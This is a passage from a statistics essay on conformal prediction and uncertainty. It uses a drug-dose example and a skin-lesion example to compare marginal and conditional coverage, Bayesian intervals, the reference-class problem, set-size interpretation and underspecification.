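No useful method can satisfy the condition for every f. Gibbs and colleagues satisfy it for every non-negative weighting that is a linear combination of a fixed, finite list of functions, and give approximate guarantees for some richer classes. Areces, Cheng and colleagues (2024) describe weighted coverage as more general than marginal coverage and harder to achieve.

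The doctor could pursue such coverage by letting the margin vary with the features. One practical way is to apply quantile regression to the calibration errors, fitting a line against dose so that 90% of the errors fall below it. Duchi, in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, calls quantile regression on held-out data the natural method for this problem and studies how well it works. For patient B, however, the doctor would have to extend that line far beyond the doses in the calibration data.

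Lee and Ren instead propose treating the miss rate as a curve over all possible patients and limiting the size of the whole curve, whereas marginal coverage limits only its average. They mainly measure size with the L² norm, which is the root mean square. Suppose that 90% of patients have a miss rate of 5% and the other 10% have a miss rate of 55%. The average is 10%, so the method has 90% marginal coverage. The root mean square is 18%, so the method fails if the limit on the L² norm is 10%.

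A 10% limit on the root mean square of the miss rate means that no more than 4% of patients can have a miss rate above 50%, whereas a 10% limit on the average would allow almost 20%. To get a guarantee that holds for any distribution, Lee and Ren apply the limit to weighted averages of the miss rate, for example over patients with similar features. In their simulations and in a test on abalone measurements, the method also controlled the miss rates at exact feature values well. Where ordinary conformal sets already had about the same miss rate for everyone, the new sets were similar to them.

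These methods improve on a single average, and a hospital with thousands of records should probably use one of them. They help patient B much less, because the few patients with high miss rates may be the ones on unusual doses.

### The Bayesian reply

If the linear model is true, the Bayesian interval of ±10.0 mmHg has the coverage B wants at her own dose. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the theorem relies on populations in which something strange happens in a narrow range of doses, and the linear model excludes those populations.

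However, B's interval is reliable only if the line holds at dose 15. As before, if the drug's effect levels off at dose 10, coverage for her falls to about 50%. B can therefore choose between a guarantee that is mostly about other people and a probability about patients on her own dose that depends on an assumption nobody has checked there. If the doctor has good pharmacological reasons to expect a linear response, the probability is more useful to B. Without such reasons, neither interval is good evidence about what will happen to B, and the doctor should say so.

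### The reference-class problem

The Bayesian interval is the same for every patient on dose 15, so it still describes a group, although a narrower one. The same difficulty arises for A. Suppose her doctor wants to know the probability that her blood pressure will fall by more than 15 mmHg. In the earlier version of the example, patients who eat little salt respond 3 mmHg more than the line predicts and the others 3 mmHg less. About one in four of all patients on dose 5 then has a fall of more than 15 mmHg, but the proportion is one in two among those who eat little salt and about one in a hundred among the others.

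If A eats little salt, she belongs both to the group with a frequency of one in four and to the group with a frequency of one in two. Both figures are correct. Philosophers call the question of which group should determine her probability the reference-class problem. Choosing the narrowest group doesn't solve it, because that group contains only A, and the frequency in it is either 0 or 1.

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that this problem affects Bayesian and other interpretations of probability, not only those that define probability as a frequency. In a 2017 paper, the statistician Philip Dawid compared many possible meanings of "individual risk" and concluded that the concept remains elusive.

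In practice, the doctor chooses a reference class by choosing which features to record and which model relates them to the outcome. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can go wrong even with an excellent model whose probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match the actual frequencies. If such a model gives a group of patients a 25% probability of a large fall, 25% of them have one. But if the model does not include salt intake and the doctor has asked A about her diet, the doctor should use 50%. A calibrated probability is a safe basis for a decision only when the decision-maker has no relevant information that the model lacks.

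The size of the prediction set can also define a reference class, as a commenter on Hullman's 2024 post about when conformal sets are helpful pointed out. Suppose a classifier produces 90% prediction sets for 1,000 skin lesions. For 600 of them the set contains a single diagnosis, which is right 500 times. For the other 400 it contains several diagnoses and always includes the right one. Overall coverage is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%, but a single diagnosis is right only 83% of the time. A doctor who sees one diagnosis will probably assume it is at least 90% reliable.

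### Whether anyone needs the interval

An insurer or a hospital administrator, unlike the patient, may have good reason to care only about the average over many cases. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, revisits the psychologist Paul Meehl's thesis that statistical rules predict better than clinicians do. Recht offers a theoretical explanation and stresses that it requires few possible outcomes, machine-readable data, and predictions and decisions that are judged only on average.

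Recht is also a persistent critic of prediction intervals. In 2024 he criticised conformal prediction in a series of posts, which Hullman summarised and answered. Recht objected that the method lacks conditional coverage, and that acting on a prediction often changes the distribution of later cases, so that exchangeability fails. His most interesting objection is that it hardly matters whether an interval was right if there is recourse, meaning that the decision can be corrected later. If a doctor can change the treatment after a wrong prediction, he argued, point predictions with later corrections are nearly optimal.

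Recht's *Unimaginative Uncertainty* (October 2026) extended the criticism to error bars in general. He argues that the probability attached to an interval depends on a chain of modelling decisions that nobody can verify, and he sees no way to quantify the uncertainty in that chain. He writes that a good engineer just doubles the error bars. He grants that a probability of rain helps people decide whether to take an umbrella, but he finds it unclear how an interval for economic growth would change a policy. The economist Charles Manski lists many sources of uncertainty, and Recht thinks only a couple of them can be quantified. He thinks people want a plan for what to do if the forecast fails.

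This is sensible advice for patient B. The doctor could start her on dose 8, measure the fall and raise the dose gradually. Each step would provide evidence of how B herself responds, which no interval based on other patients' records can provide. The difference between ±6.9 and ±10.0 then matters much less.

But the argument only works when mistakes are easy to correct. One of Hullman's readers replied that many medical decisions leave little room for correction, because the options after a wrong diagnosis are usually worse than the original ones. The statistician Andrew Gelman similarly argued in the same discussion that uncertainty matters much more in a single large decision than in a long series of low-stakes ones, where one can act on expected values and adapt. His example is a candidate forecast to get 49% of the vote, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The point prediction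 is a defeat, but with a normal distribution the candidate would still win about 37% of the time.

Hullman accepts most of Recht's criticisms of the guarantee but still thinks the sets are useful, partly because a doctor can tell from a longer set that a case is harder.

### How to act on a prediction set

Gelman's example requires a probability, which a prediction set doesn't provide. Hullman and colleagues, who include Gelman, explain that there is no single correct way to use a prediction set to minimise expected loss, because the set doesn't show which of its members are more likely.

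They give an example with three possible states, which one can think of as diagnoses. A doctor initially gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, then sees a 95% prediction set that contains only the last two. One doctor might give the set a probability of 95% and keep the original two-to-one odds within it, which makes the second diagnosis 63% probable and the third 32%. Another might forget the original odds and consider the two equally likely. Neither follows Bayes' rule, which would require knowing how often this particular set appears with each diagnosis.

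Hullman and colleagues report a result by Shayan Kiyani and others (2025) that gives the best strategy for decision-makers who want to protect themselves against the worst case and know only the prediction set and its coverage. They should consider the worst outcome in the set for each action, then choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad.

The weakness of this strategy is that under a 90% target, all missed diagnoses count equally, however harmful they are. In the skin-lesion example, suppose a biopsy does 1 unit of harm whatever the lesion is, while skipping it does no harm if the lesion is a mole and 50 units if it is a melanoma. If the set contains both diagnoses, the cautious doctor orders the biopsy, which is right. But the set in that example excluded every diagnosis with an estimated probability below 0.15. If melanoma has a probability of 0.05, the set excludes it and the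 doctor skips the biopsy. That decision is wrong, because the expected harm of skipping is 0.05 × 50, or 2.5 units, compared with 1 unit for the biopsy.

Probabilities would therefore be better than a set if the doctor could trust them. But Hullman and colleagues note that the number of cases needed to guarantee calibrated probabilities grows exponentially with the number of possible labels, and that a neural network's own probabilities are often unreliable. With hundreds of possible diagnoses, a set with guaranteed average coverage may be the best option available.

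### Experiments with people

People may not follow any of these strategies exactly. Hullman and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians described using prediction sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment risky, or to identify patients who should stay in hospital. They also cite an experiment in which people labelled images more accurately when they had to choose from the prediction set. Under that rule, people don't have to decide how much to trust the set, but they can't choose the right label when the set omits it.

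Hullman describes another image-labelling experiment, from her own lab, in which people were free to disagree with the model. Participants saw either no prediction, the model's top label with its probability, the top ten labels with their probabilities, or a conformal set with a 95% target. Some photographs came from the model's training distribution, and the researchers had altered others to differ from that distribution.

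On the ordinary photographs, the conformal sets offered little advantage over the top label or the top ten, and for some types of image they made people less accurate. The sets averaged about 11 labels for easy images and 30 for hard ones. On the altered photographs, the averages rose to about 17 and 61, and some sets had more than a hundred labels, but people were slightly more accurate with the sets than with either alternative.

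The likely reason is that the sets contained the right answer more often. Among the altered photographs, the top label was right for 70%, the top ten included the right label for 83%, and the conformal set included it for 95%. The experiment therefore can't show whether people benefited from a set whose length varied with the image's difficulty or just from a longer list.

A preregistered randomised trial separates the two better. Its researchers, replying to Hullman's first post, reported that people were more accurate, by a statistically significant margin, with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage guarantee. Since the guarantee was the same, the gain presumably came from the varying size of the conformal sets, which let people see which cases were hard and left them fewer labels to consider in the easy ones. The marginal guarantee does not ensure that set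 size reflects difficulty, which depends on how well the model and the score distinguish hard cases from easy ones.

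## Which sources of uncertainty the width of a conformal interval reflects

Suppose a conformal method gives a patient a margin of ±8 mmHg. The margin may be that wide because people respond differently to the drug (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the doctor's model is poor (epistemic uncertainty), and researchers disagree about which of these the width reflects. According to *CLEAR* (2025), most conformal methods, including conformalized quantile regression, capture only aleatoric uncertainty. Walls, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification*, expect prediction sets for categories to have much the same limitation, because the scores come from a single model's probabilities. Sale, Javanmardi and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Prediction*, conclude that both kinds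 contribute to the width but can't be told apart afterwards. Others look for information about the model elsewhere in the conformal calculation, in the p-values or in the effect of refitting.

Much of the conflict disappears once one separates the average width of the intervals from the differences in width between patients.

### Noise and model error in one threshold

Sale and colleagues write the outcome as Y = f(X) + ε, where f is the true relation and ε is the noise. The model's error is δ(X) = f(X) − f̂(X), the gap between the true relation and the fitted one. The absolute error for a calibration patient is then

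|Y − f̂(X)| = |ε + δ(X)|

Let F(t | x) be the probability that this error is at most t for patients with features x. With a perfect model, F(t | x) depends only on the noise. Without noise, the error at x is always exactly |δ(x)|. But the split method doesn't work out F(t | x) for each kind of patient. It pools the errors of all the calibration patients, and their distribution is the average

F(t) = E[ F(t | X) ]

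With many calibration patients, the threshold q is the value at which F(q) = 1 − α. Noise and model error both affect q through the same average, so many different combinations of the two would give the same q.

Suppose one clinic has a perfect model and noise with a standard deviation of 5 mmHg. A second clinic has noise with a standard deviation of 3 mmHg, and its model's error varies between patients with a standard deviation of 4 mmHg. If the noise and the model's error are normal and independent, the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 5 mmHg in both clinics, because 3² + 4² = 5². Both clinics therefore get a 90% margin of 1.645 × 5, or about 8.2 mmHg, however many calibration patients they have. The second clinic could reduce its margin to about 4.9 mmHg by learning the true relation. The first clinic's model is already perfect, so it would have to record new features to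 reduce its margin.

The same margin also gives individual patients different coverage in the two clinics. Every patient in the first clinic has 90% coverage, but in the second, coverage is 99% for a patient for whom the model is exactly right and 53% for one for whom it is off by 8 mmHg.

The second clinic's doctor can refit the model on half the training patients. If the margin grows noticeably, some of the original margin was probably error from limited data. This check wouldn't detect a wrong model family, because a straight line fitted to a curve has about the same margin with 1,000 patients as with 10,000.

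Sale and colleagues also consider the case where the noise and the model error are the same for everyone. The single threshold then suits everyone, and the width reflects both sources for each patient. If only the noise varies, they recommend dividing each error by an accurate estimate of the noise, arguing that the scaled errors then have the same distribution for every patient. Strictly, this requires the constant model error to be zero. For example, if the line is 3 mmHg too low for everybody, and the noise has a standard deviation of 4 mmHg for half the patients and 8 mmHg for the rest, the line is off by 0.75 standard deviations for the first half but only 0.375 for the second. With a 90% target, coverage is then about 87% for the first half and 93% for the second.

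### How much of the width is model error

Bianchi's *Conformal Prediction*, an essay on finance, considers the suspicion that conformal intervals for investment returns measure only volatility, and concludes that it is half right. The calibration errors include the actual error of the fitted model, so the interval's width partly reflects estimation error. But the method uses only the error of the one model the analyst has, and does not average over the models that other training samples might have produced, in the way that Bayesian inference averages over the posterior.

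Bianchi points out that for a linear model with normal noise, the variance from estimation error is about p/n times the noise variance, where p is the number of parameters and n the number of training cases. The doctor's line has two parameters and twenty training patients, so this ratio is 10%. On average over the population, estimation error adds 1.6 to the noise variance of 16. This widens the 90% margin from ±6.6 mmHg for a perfectly known line to about ±6.9 mmHg.

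Nearly all of the width in the dose example therefore comes from noise. In large collections of stock returns, with very many records per parameter, Bianchi finds that estimation error widens the intervals by less than 1%, and the Bayesian interval is almost the same as the conformal one.

The width of a conformal interval mostly reflects noise when the model is good and the data are plentiful, but the method does not ensure this. A doctor whose model ignored the dose would get a margin of about ±9.5, and about half the variance behind it would come from the missing dose.

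The width of a conformal interval does not always reflect differences in uncertainty between patients. The estimation error has a variance of 0.8 for patient A and 20.8 for patient B, but both get a margin based on the average of 1.6. Widths vary between patients only if the score makes them vary, and the differences then reflect whatever the analyst put into the score. In conformalized quantile regression, they reflect the estimated local spread of outcomes, because a poor model enlarges the correction equally for A and B.

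*CLEAR*'s claim therefore fairly describes why one patient's interval is wider than another's under this method, but not what determines the average width. *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (2025) illustrates the consequence with standard split conformal intervals that have valid marginal coverage but are far too narrow where data are scarce. To remedy this, it includes model uncertainty in the score.

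### Average set size as a measure of information

Zhang and Bates (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, give a more precise account of what average set size measures when the outcome is a category. They assign each prediction set a loss equal to the number of labels in it, plus a penalty of 1/λ if the true label is missing. If λ is 0.15, missing the true label adds as much to the loss as 6.7 extra labels. Adding a label increases the set's size by 1 and reduces the expected penalty by 6.7 times the label's probability, so it is worthwhile when that probability is at least 0.15. The best set therefore contains every label whose true probability is at least λ. With its simplest score, the split method returns a set of the same form, but it uses the model's probabilities instead of the true ones and finds the cut-off by calibration.

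The expected loss of the best set measures uncertainty, and the amount by which a new feature lowers it measures the information in that feature. Zhang and Bates prove that when the analyst adds a feature, the reduction in average set size lies between two such information measures, apart from one term for the finite calibration set and another for model error. Averaging the information measure over λ from 0 to 1 gives exactly the mutual information used in the Bayesian section, here between the feature and the outcome.

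With an accurate model and a large calibration set, average set size therefore indicates how much uncertainty about the outcome remains given the recorded features, which this comparison calls noise. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* cites a related result that bounds the average size of the optimal set using the entropy of the outcome given the features. Neither result provides much information about a poor model, which may fail to use an informative feature and so leave the sets as large as they were without it.

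How much a feature shrinks the prediction sets also depends on the coverage target. Zhang and Bates constructed two features with nearly the same mutual information. One shrank the sets more at coverage targets above 60%, and the other did so at lower targets.

### Set size and disagreement among annotators

If set size reflects noise, it should be larger for images that people find ambiguous. Hagos and Lundström (2025), in *Performance of Conformal Prediction in Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty*, tested this on four collections of images that several people had labelled. They trained eight neural networks on each collection and applied three conformal scores to each network: the simple probability score, the cumulative score described earlier, and a version of the cumulative score that penalises large sets. For each of the 96 combinations, they calculated the rank correlation between the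 size of an image's prediction set and the number of different labels people had given the image. They also calculated the correlation between set size and the entropy of the network's probabilities.

| Images | Share with more than one human label | Correlation with number of human labels | Correlation with entropy of the network's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10H) | 56% | 0.02 to 0.26 | 0.09 to 0.61 |
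| Satellite images (MLRSNet) | 97% | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.25 to 0.90 |
| Facial expressions (FER+) | 70% | 0.17 to 0.41 | 0.79 to 0.94 |
| Varied photographs (ImageNet-ReaL) | 16% | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0.81 to 0.95 |

Only two of the 96 correlations with human labels exceeded 0.4. Hagos and Lundström caution against uncritically treating set size as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty.

Some of the low correlations result more from how the comparison was made than from conformal prediction itself. On the small photographs, the simple score gave sets averaging 1.04 labels, so there was little variation in set size to correlate with anything. The analysis also left out empty sets, which this score tends to produce for the hardest images. A satellite image of an airport may well show aeroplanes too, so two people who choose different labels for it can both be right, and their disagreement doesn't mean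 that either is unsure.

Counting labels is also crude, because one dissenter among fifty people counts as much as an even split. For two of the collections, Hagos and Lundström were able to use the entropy of the human labels instead, but the correlations were only slightly higher, reaching at most 0.27 for the small photographs and 0.46 for the faces.

The last column of the table suggests a better explanation. On two of the collections, set size follows the network's probabilities very closely, so if those probabilities don't reflect human disagreement, the sets can't either. The networks were reasonably well calibrated, but a network can be right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident even if its probabilities don't identify the images people disagree about. Set size is therefore better evidence of the model's estimate of the noise in a case than of the actual noise.

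Ordinary calibration also treats one recorded label as the truth, so a prediction set need not include a label that only a minority of annotators chose. Monte Carlo conformal prediction, which Stutz and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead draws the calibration labels at random from the annotators' votes. Walls and colleagues tried it on images of radio galaxies, which astronomers sort into two main classes and a hybrid class. Set size correlated at 0.30 with the entropy of the astronomers' labels and at 0.15 with the predictive entropy of a Bayesian neural network.

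Walls and colleagues take these results to mean that the conformal and Bayesian measures capture fundamentally different aspects of uncertainty. That may be right, but the evidence is weak. The test set had only about 157 images, so the difference between 0.30 and 0.15 could easily be due to chance. Each image had fewer than five labels on average, and several astronomers said they chose the same class whenever the image was too blurred to decide, which made the labels for some ambiguous galaxies unanimous. The prediction sets were also unstable, since almost all of them contained one label at 84% coverage but many contained two or three at 85%.

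### P-values as a set of distributions

Two cases with the same prediction set can have quite different p-values. Suppose the 90% sets for two skin lesions both contain harmless mole and melanoma. The p-values of mole, melanoma and "something else" are 1, 0.30 and 0.04 for the first lesion, and 1, 0.90 and 0.04 for the second. Melanoma is much harder to dismiss for the second lesion, but the set size is 2 for both.

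Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) use this extra information in *Quantifying Epistemic Predictive Uncertainty in Conformal Prediction* by treating the p-values as upper limits on probabilities. The probability of any group of labels can be at most the largest p-value in the group. The set of all probability distributions that satisfy these limits is called a credal set. For the first lesion, the probability of melanoma can be between 0 and 0.30, and for the second, between 0 and 0.90.

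This interpretation fits the prediction sets exactly. Under the limits for the first lesion, the probability of a mole could be as low as 0.70, so a 90% set can't contain only "mole". The probability of a mole or melanoma is at least 0.96, so the 90% set contains both. Earlier researchers had established this connection for full conformal prediction, and Chau and colleagues prove it for the split version. The connection requires the largest p-value to be 1. If the largest is below 1, they raise it to 1, which changes only the sets that would have been empty.

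They then give two single-number summaries of the credal set. The simpler one is the largest gap between the upper and lower probabilities of any group of labels, which equals the second-largest p-value. It is 0.30 for the first lesion and 0.90 for the second, as one would hope. The other takes the p-values from largest to smallest, multiplies each one after the first by its drop from the one before, and adds up the results. It gives 0.22 for the first lesion and 0.12 for the second, so it ranks the first lesion as more uncertain, although that is apparently the easier case.

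For numerical outcomes, by contrast, Chau and colleagues prove that their summary is the same for every patient when the score is the absolute error. With nineteen calibration patients, the p-value is 1 at the predicted fall and drops in steps of 0.05 as the candidate outcome moves away from it, and these steps are the same for patients A and B. The summary is also the same for every patient with scaled errors and with the score used in conformalized quantile regression. The widths may differ between patients with those scores, but only because the estimated scale or curves differ, since the comparison with the calibration set adds nothing specific to a patient.

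The width of an interval can still be informative despite the proof. The summaries depend only on the heights of the steps, not on how far apart they are in mmHg. If the doctor scales the errors and estimates twice as much noise at dose 15 as at dose 5, B's steps are twice as wide as A's. This difference is useful information, but it was already in the doctor's noise estimate before calibration.

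Chau and colleagues therefore ran experiments only on classification, comparing the two summaries with set sizes at five coverage targets. In one group of experiments, they repeatedly gave a classifier the label of the image or record it was most uncertain about. After 300 of these labels, accuracy on one digit dataset was 97.8% with the better summary and 97.0% with the best set size. On a dataset of letters, the figures were 82.0% and 81.3%. On two other digit datasets, the differences were under half a percentage point.

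In the other group, a classifier declined to answer on the most uncertain images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of images declined was 88.3%, compared with 86.8% for the best set size. The gains on three other collections were at most 0.3 points.

These results show that the p-values contain some useful information that set size discards. They don't show that this information concerns the model, because a classifier gains from declining a case whether the case is noisy or unfamiliar. Chau and colleagues call the quantity epistemic, but a high p-value for melanoma may mean either that the lesion truly resembles both diagnoses or that the classifier was trained on too few like it.

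### Refitting on each candidate label

Full conformal prediction provides a more direct link to model uncertainty because it adds the new case to the data with each candidate outcome and refits the model. If the existing data leave the model undecided about that case, one extra record will change the prediction a lot. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, call the resulting rise in the label's probability the model's "formability" and prove that, for exact Bayesian inference,

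posterior variance = mean probability × rise after adding the label

The mean and variance here are taken over the probabilities that the plausible models give the label. Suppose two equally plausible models give melanoma probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The mean is 0.7 and the variance is 0.04. Adding the lesion to the data as a melanoma makes the first model more plausible, because it gave that label the higher probability. The models' weights change from 1/2 each to 0.9/1.4 and 0.5/1.4, or about 0.64 and 0.36. The new mean is 0.757, a rise of 0.057, and 0.7 × 0.057 is 0.04, in agreement with the formula. If both models had given a probability of 0.7, the variance would have been zero, and adding the label would not have changed the weights or the mean.

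To prove this in general, let p be a model's probability of the label and w the mean of p over the posterior. Adding the label multiplies each model's weight by p, so the new mean is E[p²]/w. The mean therefore rises by (E[p²] − w²)/w, which is the variance of p divided by w.

Something very similar happens in the dose example. With all thirty-nine patients in the fit, the posterior variance of the line's prediction is about 0.4 for patient A and 10.7 for patient B. When the doctor adds a candidate outcome and refits, the line moves towards it by a fraction equal to

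posterior variance / (posterior variance + noise variance)

This is about 2.5% of the way for A and the 40% mentioned earlier for B. The full conformal interval was ±6.6 mmHg for A and about ±11 mmHg for B.

The split margin was ±6.9 for both. The full method gives A a slightly narrower interval because it fits the line to more patients, and B a much wider one because the line shifts so easily at dose 15. Zargarbashi and colleagues attribute the difference between full and split sets in general to these two opposing effects. In experiments on photographs and on a network of scientific papers, the full sets were larger than the split sets when there were few calibration cases. The gap narrowed with more calibration cases or fewer features, and eventually the full sets became smaller.

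Zargarbashi and colleagues found that running both methods and comparing the set sizes is a poor way to measure model uncertainty, mainly because a label is either in the set or out of it. If melanoma's probability rises from 0.70 to 0.757 and the cut-off stays at 0.15, the set doesn't change, even though the models disagree.

Multiplying the rise by the mean probability works better because it gives a continuous estimate of the variance. In tests on images and graphs, this estimate often detected wrong predictions about as well as the best existing methods, including ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, and sometimes better. In a synthetic example, Zargarbashi and colleagues moved three classes of data towards a point midway between them. The model's probabilities at that point stayed at one third each, so their entropy didn't change, but the estimated variance fell, as it should with more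 data nearby.

But the exact formula requires a posterior, and refitting an ordinary neural network gives only one best setting of its weights. The formula is therefore an approximation for such networks, and it relies on each refit finding that best setting. The refits also take a lot of computation, because a problem with ten labels needs ten of them for every new case. For language models, Zargarbashi and colleagues replaced the refit with a single small update, but they leave open how best to define the measure for these models.

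Even with exact inference, refitting cannot reveal an error that all the models under consideration share, such as assuming that a drug's effect increases linearly with dose when it levels off.

### What carries over to the split version

A split conformal set uses no information from refitting, because the split method does not refit the model. It would treat the two melanoma examples identically. Melanoma gets the same score and the same cut-off whether its probability of 0.7 is the average of 0.9 and 0.5 or both models gave 0.7.

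Model error still affects that cut-off, but only through the calibration cases. If the plausible models disagree about many kinds of lesion, the one the doctor uses will probably make more errors on the calibration cases, and the prediction sets will grow for every patient. If they disagree only about a rare kind, few or no calibration cases will reveal the disagreement. A patient with that kind of lesion may then get a short list of diagnoses even though another model that fits the data equally well would have given a different list.

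## Why a strange outcome is not the same as an undetermined model

A nonconformity score measures how unusual an outcome is under a single fitted model, so a large score does not show that the data leave the right model in doubt. The score can be large even when all the good models agree, and small when they contradict one another.

### What each quantity compares

A nonconformity score such as the absolute error, |y − f(x)|, depends on both the outcome y and the doctor's model f. Before the outcome occurs, the doctor can only calculate the score each candidate outcome would have.

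Underspecification concerns a whole set of models. The doctor chooses a small tolerance ε and considers every model in the family whose held-out error is within ε of the lowest. Researchers call this the Rashomon set. The survey *The Curious Case of Arbitrariness in Machine Learning* (2025) traces the name to Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, whose characters give conflicting accounts of the same event. For a patient with features x, one measure of the disagreement in the set is

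range(x) = largest f(x) − smallest f(x)

where f now stands for each model in the set in turn. This formula contains no outcome, so the doctor can estimate the range as soon as the patient arrives. But doing so requires other models, which the split conformal method never trains.

The range also depends on the tolerance, and *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) notes that the right tolerance depends on the application. In the dose example, suppose the doctor accepts any line whose expected squared error is at most 0.8 (5% of the noise variance) above the lowest possible. Their predictions lie within 0.9 mmHg of the best line's for patient A and within 4.6 mmHg for patient B. Quadrupling the tolerance would double both figures.

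The related term "predictive multiplicity" comes from *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019). It means that models with nearly equal accuracy make conflicting predictions for the same case. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) use it only for conflicts over cases like those in the training data. They use "underspecification" for models that do equally well on such cases but differ on cases from another distribution.

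### Two readings that are always equal

Suppose a laboratory measures one blood marker with two machines, and in every record so far the two readings are equal. The doctor wants to predict the marker's level a week later with the formula

prediction = w₁ × first reading + w₂ × second reading

In the records, the later level equals the reading on average, with some noise. The doctor can therefore infer from the data that the weights add up to 1, but not what each weight is. If both readings are 7, the prediction is 7 whether the weights are 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or a half each.

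A new patient arrives with readings of 10 and 2. The three pairs of weights predict 10, 2 and 6. The records give no reason to prefer one prediction over another, and a million more records with equal readings wouldn't either.

The nineteen calibration patients all have equal readings too, so the three models make identical errors on them. If the conformal threshold is 1, the new patient's 90% interval is [9, 11], [1, 3] or [5, 7], depending on which model the doctor fits. At most one of these intervals can contain the outcome. Each model still has at least 90% coverage on average over the patients who might arrive. A doctor who fits only one model sees a narrow interval and no sign that the other two would give different ones.

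A Bayesian would notice the problem. The prediction for this patient can be written as

10w₁ + 2w₂ = 6 × (w₁ + w₂) + 4 × (w₁ − w₂)

The data fix the first term at 6 but contain no information about w₁ − w₂, so the prior alone determines the spread of that difference. If the weights have independent normal priors centred on 0.5 with standard deviation 0.5, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.71. The Bayesian prediction is then 6, with a model uncertainty of 4 × 0.71, or about 2.8. With a prior standard deviation of 0.05, the prediction is still 6 but the model uncertainty is only 0.28. The data are the same in both cases, so the Bayesian analysis shows that something is undetermined, but the size of the model uncertainty depends on the assumed prior.

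In an ensemble, the starting values have the same role as the prior, as in Young's linear models. Suppose the doctor trains the model by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Because the two readings are always equal, every adjustment changes both weights by the same amount, so their difference stays the same. A run that starts with weights of 0.9 and −0.3 ends with 1.1 and −0.1 and predicts 10.8. If the starting values vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, the trained models' predictions for this patient have a standard deviation of 2.8, just as in the first Bayesian analysis. But if both weights start at zero in every run, they end up equal and every run predicts 6, even though the doctor has no more information than before.

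Their agreement could even be misleading. If one of the machines is broken, the later level will probably be near 10 or near 2, so 6 is the least plausible of the three predictions.

### Why the score does not detect unfamiliar patients

Jessica Hullman notes that some medical papers describe the nonconformity score as a measure of how strange a new patient is. Some treat this strangeness as absolute, while others treat it as relative to the training data and suggest that the score can detect a change of population. She considers this a misinterpretation because the score compares a patient's features and outcome, taken as a pair, with what the model has learned. Patient B, whose dose is far outside the training data, gets the same ±6.9 mmHg interval as patient A.

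A doctor can measure how strange a patient is with a score based only on the features, such as the distance of the dose from 5. B's distance is 10. If none of the nineteen calibration patients is that far from 5, B's p-value is 1/20, which is some evidence that B comes from a different population. Angelopoulos and colleagues treat this kind of outlier detection as an extension of conformal prediction, separate from constructing a prediction set for one case.

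The same score would be useless for prediction sets. Every candidate fall for B would score 10, which is above the threshold, so B's set would be empty. A's set would contain every possible fall.

Unfamiliar features don't necessarily lead to disagreement either. A patient whose readings are 100 and 100 may be far from anyone in the records, but every pair of weights that sums to 1 predicts 100. Readings of 10 and 2 can each be ordinary even though the combination is new.

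When the outcome is a category, the conformal calculation does give some indication, before the outcome occurs, that a case is unfamiliar, because the doctor can compare the p-values of all the labels. In *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) used summaries of these p-values to distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from images in other collections. One of the better summaries ranked a CIFAR-100 image as more uncertain than a CIFAR-10 image 86.2% of the time, where 50% is chance. For a newer collection of the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10, the figure was only 60.1%.

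However, the entropy of the classifier's own probabilities scored 85.7% and 59.9%, so nearly all of this information was available before calibration. The size of the 90% prediction set did no better than chance on either collection.

### The four combinations

Suppose the doctor uses the first reading alone, so the weights are 1 and 0, and considers only weights between 0 and 1. A week later, the outcome is known and the doctor can calculate both quantities. Each can be low or high:

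| Readings | Level a week later | Nonconformity score | Range of good models' predictions | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 6.3 | 0.3 (low) | 0 (low) | An ordinary patient |
| 6 and 6 | 9.0 | 3.0 (high) | 0 (low) | Unusual noise, a recording error, or something that every model leaves out |
| 10 and 2 | 9.8 | 0.2 (low) | 8 (high) | The doctor's model happens to use the right reading |
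| 10 and 2 | 2.1 | 7.9 (high) | 8 (high) | The doctor's model uses the wrong reading |

The outcome of 9.0 is very surprising, but it doesn't help the doctor choose the weights, because all the good models predicted 6. The outcome of 9.8 is hardly unusual under the doctor's model, yet it is the first good evidence about which reading to trust. If the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.6, this one outcome reduces the first Bayesian's model uncertainty from 2.8 to 0.6 and moves the prediction for such a patient from 6 to 9.6. The prediction of the Bayesian with the narrow prior moves only from 6 to 6.7.

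Errors that every model shares can also come from the data. The skin-lesion network that relied on surgical ink is an example, because any network trained on those photographs would gain accuracy by using the ink. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. They retrain models to distinguish it from underspecification, since identically trained models should share a structural defect but can differ widely in behavior that the data don't determine.

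### Why the p-values cannot reveal the number of good models

The readings example is extreme, but conformal p-values don't reveal underspecification for a general reason. If the scores are exchangeable and have no ties, the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank among the twenty, so the p-value of the true outcome is equally likely to be any multiple of 0.05 from 0.05 to 1. This holds whether the model uses the first reading, the second or their average.

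The argument depends only on the order of twenty scores from one model, so it holds whether that model is the only one that fits or one of a million. An auditor who collected the p-values of the true outcomes for thousands of new patients, each with a fresh calibration set, would see the same flat distribution in both cases.

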